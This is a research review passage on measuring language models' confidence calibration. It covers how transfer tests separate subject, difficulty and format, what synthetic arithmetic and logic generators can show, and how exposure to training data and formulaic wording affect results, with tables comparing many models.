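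On TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.67, and the same kind of correction lowered their error from 0.12 to 0.08. A small sample is therefore most useful when the model's estimates already rank its answers well and are wrong mainly because they are too high or too low overall. The sample must come from the same model and have the same mix of easy and hard questions as the intended use.

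### What a test of transfer should report

Studies often call a test set "out-of-distribution" without separating changes in subject, difficulty and format. The table separates these changes for some of the comparisons above.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy, training → test | Subject | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → GSMHard (Llama-3.1-8B) | 82% → 35% | Same | Same |
| SimpleQA → TriviaQA (gpt-oss-20b) | 4% → 65% | Similar | Same |
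| BigMathDigits → GPQA (smaller CALIBER model) | 78% → 38% | Different | Numbers → four options |
| BigMathDigits → SimpleQA (smaller CALIBER model) | 78% → 5% | Different | Numbers → short text |
| HotPotQA-Modified → six datasets (RLCR) | 62% → 56% | Mostly different | Mixed |

Only the GSM8K comparison comes close to changing difficulty alone. The GPQA comparison changes everything at once, including the chance of guessing correctly. Studies that train on questions with one correct answer and test on questions with several correct answers should list that as a change of format too.

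Researchers should also report the range of the training labels or, when the labels are just right or wrong, how success rates vary across the training questions. A test on easier questions means little if the training data had almost no examples of success. HotPotQA-Modified has a wide range by design, because the amount of relevant text varies between questions.

Knowing the accuracy on both the training and test tasks also lets us compare a method with two constant confidence levels, as we did earlier for GPT-3. One constant is set at the training accuracy and the other, which is harder to beat, at the test accuracy. A method that can't beat the first has carried over nothing useful. The table shows this comparison for the smaller CALIBER model, using Brier scores and the model's 78% accuracy on BigMathDigits.

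| Test set | Constant at 78% | CALIBER | Constant at test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPQA | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

CALIBER beat both constant-confidence baselines on TriviaQA, so its confidence carried over well from mathematics to trivia. On GPQA, it did about as well as the baseline set at the test accuracy. On SimpleQA, its average confidence fell sharply, to at most 35%, but the model was right only 5% of the time.

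## What synthetic tests can and cannot show

A question generator lets researchers make questions harder or easier while keeping the subject and format the same, which they must do to isolate the effect of difficulty on a model's confidence. It also computes the correct answers, so nobody has to decide whether a vague reply counts as right. The supply of new questions is almost unlimited. For example, there are 8.1 million ways to multiply a three-digit number by a four-digit one. In a few cases, such as LifeEval's guesses about age at death, the designer knows the true probability that an answer is correct.

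Generated tests can still give ambiguous results, and the two that vary the number of correct answers both do.

### Format and difficulty change together

In Lin and colleagues' CalibratedMath tests, GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the Add-subtract training set and 65% on the Multi-answer set, which also involves new concepts such as prime numbers. After training on Add-subtract, GPT-3 was underconfident on the Multi-answer questions. Perhaps it didn't raise its confidence enough for easier questions, or perhaps having several correct answers lowered its confidence. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

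Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in MACE by using one template per subject and changing only details such as the range of years, which they argue keeps difficulty comparable. But Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on questions with six. When a question covers several years, a model that cannot name the 1987 winner can still answer correctly by naming the 1988 winner.

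It's hard to predict how much easier the extra answers make a question. If the model had an independent 48% chance of knowing each winner, it would know at least one of six 98% of the time. Accuracy rose far less than this would predict, so the model probably knows either many of an award's winners or hardly any.

MACE's main result still holds despite the change in difficulty, because easier questions should raise confidence, but consistency-based confidence fell. The change does inflate the gap between confidence and accuracy, since about half of that gap came from the rise in accuracy.

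### A design that crosses the two

Arithmetic allows a cleaner comparison. "Name a multiple of 7 between 88 and 94" has one correct answer, 91. "Name a multiple of 7 between 79 and 99" has three: 84, 91 and 98. Counting the endpoints, the first range has 7 numbers and the second has 21, so a random guess from either range is right one time in seven.

The wider range may still be easier, because the model can pick whichever multiple is most familiar. The researcher can compensate by using larger numbers in the three-answer version. They would generate sub-tasks across many divisors and number lengths, measure the model's accuracy on each, and choose two pairs with matching accuracy. The accuracies in this table are invented.

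| | Model is right 40% of the time | Model is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | A multiple of 37 between 4,052 and 4,088 | A multiple of 7 between 88 and 94 |
| Three correct answers | A multiple of 37 between 60,330 and 60,440 | A multiple of 7 between 3,520 and 3,540 |

Comparing rows shows the effect of format at equal accuracy, and comparing columns shows the effect of difficulty within one format. Consistency-based confidence should fail the row comparison, while P(True) and verbalized confidence could pass it. If a model with 80% accuracy divides its correct responses evenly among the correct answers, its consistency-based confidence will be about 80% when a question has one correct answer and 27% when it has three.

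This design would also show whether GPT-3 was underconfident on Multi-answer because the questions have more than one correct answer. Its mean confidence there was probably not much above 41%, while its accuracy was about 57%. If it were equally underconfident on single-answer questions that it got right 57% of the time, the number of correct answers would not be the cause.

The researcher should measure accuracy and confidence on separate batches of questions, so that chance doesn't distort the match. The matching should be repeated for every model. With 1,000 questions per sub-task, the standard error of accuracy is at most 1.6 percentage points.

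### Each test fits only some models

In 2022, models smaller than the full GPT-3 could have looked calibrated on CalibratedMath by always giving 0% confidence. Many current models have the opposite problem, because they get so many arithmetic problems right that they could look calibrated by always giving 100%. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, made up of sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. These three models made mistakes only on the 40 sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits.

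Small models can still get almost all short multiplications wrong. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five open models without letting them write out their working. Google's Gemma-4-E2B solved 40% of two-digit multiplications but 2.6% of three-digit ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of three-digit ones.

The table shows how well a model would score if it always gave 0% or always gave 100% confidence, whichever is closer to its accuracy. The last column shows the Brier score it would get if it always gave its accuracy as its confidence. Because the best possible Brier score is 0, this is also the most that any other confidence measure could improve on that constant.

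| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE of always 0% or 100% | Brier score of best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, all 220 problems | 98.6% | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, all 220 problems | 94.1% | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, the 40 longest sums | 67.5% | 0.325 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 3 × 3 digits | 26.5% | 0.265 | 0.195 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, 2 × 2 digits | 40% | 0.400 | 0.240 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, 3 × 4 digits | 0.8% | 0.008 | 0.008 |

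GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete, well within the token limit, and in the same form as its correct ones. A good confidence measure would flag such errors, but three errors are too few to test whether a measure does this. Longer sums would produce more errors, but they can also make models run out of tokens. Five open-weight models in Mohsenvand's test solved between 149 and 199 problems, and most of their failures were of this kind. Unfinished answers have no confidence to score, and leaving them out makes the test look easier than it was.

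Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Bie and colleagues allowed to run code, was the only model they tested whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as sums grew longer. It still made errors when it didn't use the code or miscopied the result. For such a model, the number of digits would be a poor guide to difficulty, and a calibration test would mostly measure whether its confidence is lower when it makes these errors.

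Other generated tasks offer a wider range. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) built adjustable tests of counting, logic, word problems and travel planning. One test gives the model a logical formula and four ways of setting its variables to true or false, and the model must choose the one that makes the formula true. Deeper formulas have more layers of nested operations. The table gives accuracy for formulas with eight variables. Guessing would give 25%.

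| Model | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 98% | 80% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 45% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 38% | 25% |

Formulas of depth 8 would make a good calibration test for o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to guessing at that depth. Newer models may need deeper formulas, which the generator can supply. Malek and colleagues recorded only accuracy, so their figures show where a calibration test would work but not how well calibrated these models were.

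Their counting, word-problem and travel scores are less useful for this purpose because a question counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model's chance of success is the same on every attempt and every question, a 45% chance per attempt is enough to score 95%. Confidence applies to one answer, so it should be compared with the 45%.

Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests can establish that a model is right on problems of every length if the model rereads its own earlier steps, as it does when it writes out its working. For any such set, there is a possible model that passes every test and then fails on a longer problem. The proof is about accuracy, but a model whose accuracy falls sharply at some untested length will stay calibrated only if its confidence falls too.

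### What the difficulty settings measure

Most generators make questions harder by adding steps. Malek and colleagues say their settings make tasks more tedious without changing the underlying difficulty. If a model has the same small chance of making a mistake at every step, it could be well calibrated on these tests just by estimating how many steps each problem has. That skill wouldn't help much with a trivia question, where the risk is that the model misremembers a fact.

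Designers can also be wrong about which questions are easy. Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and made them trivial with small edits. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They cannot. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

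The models did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, and o3's from 87.6% to 74.2%. On a subset of 64 puzzles, all nine models tested did better when the trivial version had a new setting, such as football fans instead of chameleons, so the familiar setting caused part of the drop. A model whose confidence depends on familiarity would be confidently wrong here, though nobody has measured confidence on these puzzles.

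### One label for many different questions

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sub-task labels could assign low confidence to an easy problem like 10 × 10. In 19% of two-digit multiplications, at least one of the numbers is a multiple of ten, which makes the problem about as simple as multiplying by a single digit.

Bolton and colleagues found that difficulty also varies with carrying. The product 40 × 22 needs no carries, while 99 × 55 has three columns that carry. Within each size of number, accuracy fell as carrying increased, except in the largest size, which had too few questions without carries for a comparison.

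Coarse labels also limit what a test can detect. If a sub-task mixes easy and hard questions, signed overconfidence for the whole sub-task can't show whether a model is more confident on the easy ones, so researchers should also report the Brier score for each sub-task.

Splitting sub-tasks by the number of carries would help, but only with the kinds of difficulty the researcher has thought of. When the numbers are small, researchers can test every problem instead of a sample. Bolton and colleagues tested all 8,100 two-digit multiplications, which is enough to see which kinds a model gets wrong.

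### Formulaic wording

The papers on all three generated tests describe the questions as narrow. Michael and colleagues call LifeEval "idiosyncratic" because its questions are so alike. Wang and colleagues say that MACE's templates limit the natural variety of its questions, and that it covers only short answers in English. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the content and format of their questions "did not shift much" between training and testing, and suggest trying history, biology or conversation.

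Repeated templates are a particular risk when researchers train a model to report its confidence. GPT-3 answered every question like "What is 247 less than 4895?" incorrectly, so a model could learn to report low confidence whenever it sees "less than" with large numbers. Rewording the test questions would show whether the model had learned more than this pattern.

Rewording can change accuracy too. Malek and colleagues asked models to find the negation of a logical formula whose variables were single letters, words about films or random strings. On the deepest formulas, o1 was right 75% of the time with letters, 80% with film words and 62% with random strings. Malek and colleagues write that letters were always best and random strings always worst, but their results include several exceptions, such as o1's higher score with film words than with letters.

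*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models describe risks in words, found that the subject area affected most models' calibration, with no consistent pattern. GPT-5.4 was mostly unaffected. Nobody knows in advance which wording or setting is neutral, so averaging over several is safer than choosing one.

### Exposure to the source data

A long random sum has probably never appeared in a model's training data. LifeEval's probabilities are more likely to have appeared there, because they come from public life tables. In most tests, leaked answers raise accuracy. A leaked life table could instead improve calibration while barely changing accuracy, because a model needs only a rough idea of life expectancy to guess well, but can use the table to work out how confident to be.

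Michael and colleagues checked for this by searching the models' explanations for terms that suggested knowledge of the tables. The search flagged 76% of responses, many of them for only general remarks about life expectancy. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every response, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in 22%, weak evidence in 27% and none in 51%.

The table shows how exposure varied between models. The slope measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, and 0 is ideal.

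| Model | Responses with strong evidence | Slope, all questions | Slope, no evidence | Questions with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 0.053 | 0.053 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 0.092 | 0.080 | 35 |
| o3 | 50.1% | 0.189 | 0.412 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 0.192 | 0.238 | 261 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 0.180 | 0.177 | 692 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.604 | 0.598 | 706 |
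| Claude Haiku 3 | 0% | 0.996 | 0.990 | 731 |

The hard-easy effect clearly doesn't depend on exposure, as Michael and colleagues conclude. It was strongest in Claude Haiku 3, and the judge found no strong evidence of table knowledge in any of that model's responses. The good results are more doubtful, because four of the five models with slopes below 0.2 were the ones most likely to quote table values, and three of those have fewer than 50 questions left after the check. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the best evidence that a model can adjust its confidence well on LifeEval without quoting the tables.

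The check is imperfect because a model can use a table from memory without mentioning it, and because the judge was one of the models under test. The questions left after the check also differ in difficulty from the full set. The average chance of being right fell from 54% to 42% for o3 and rose from 54% to 66% for Llama 3.1 70B. A generator could avoid the whole problem by supplying an invented life table with each question, but the model would then be calculating instead of drawing on what it knows.

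New questions can also show whether good scores on familiar ones come from memory. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted how well algorithms would perform. Their predicted ranges covered the true result 17.7% of the time on well-known datasets and 11.7% on newly generated ones. The paper takes this gap as a sign of memorization, but network size may explain it instead. Coverage on the generated datasets fell from 20.3% for the smallest networks, which is above the average for the well-known datasets, to 6.2% for the largest.

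### Do the results predict calibration on natural questions?

No published study seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who tested the same eleven models on LifeEval and five ordinary question sets. They don't compare the models' rankings, but readers can do so from their ECE figures.

| Question set | Task | Rank correlation with LifeEval ECE |
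|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Law school logic puzzles | 0.68 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is true | 0.60 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 0.28 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 0.25 |
| SciQ | School science | 0.22 |

With eleven models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.62 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the logic-puzzle correlation does. Four models solved at least 95% of the puzzles, which left them little room for overconfidence, and three of them also had the three lowest ECEs on LifeEval. This overlap could explain the correlation, and long reasoning may have helped the models on both tests.

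HaluEval is a fairer comparison because it supplies the answers, and 52% of them are correct whichever model is judging. The correlation of 0.60 is encouraging, but a single model can change it a lot. Without Claude Sonnet 4, which was 96% confident on average, it would be 0.73.

LifeEval results were a poor guide to which model would be best calibrated on the easier sets. o3 had the second-lowest ECE on LifeEval and the highest on SciQ, where it was right 98% of the time but only 83% confident.

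The direction of the calibration errors carried over from LifeEval better than the ranking did. Ten of the eleven models were underconfident on both SAT-EN and SciQ, which were easy for nearly all of them. All seven models that got fewer than half of the logic puzzles right were overconfident on them, by 26 to 55 points. LifeEval would have predicted both results, but so would any account in which confidence changes less than accuracy.

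Calibration on one natural question set doesn't reliably predict calibration on another either. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.48 on logic problems when it gave its confidence before solving them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.47 when it gave its confidence afterwards. Both models had lower ECE on trivia. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a decision model for European languages, reports an average calibration error of 0.035 when it scores each data source separately, more than twice the pooled figure. It finds that a new language matters less if the task is familiar, and recommends checking calibration again for each new task.

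Theory also gives a reason not to expect one test to stand in for another. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) treats calibration as a property of a model together with a particular distribution of questions and answers. Its theory predicts good calibration for many models trained only to predict text, but gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning or when a model writes out its reasoning. Most models now in use have had reinforcement learning, so researchers have to test whether calibration on generated arithmetic matches calibration on natural questions. A useful experiment would test several dozen models on both kinds of question, chosen so that each model is about equally accurate on both, and check whether the most overconfident models on one are also the most overconfident on the other.
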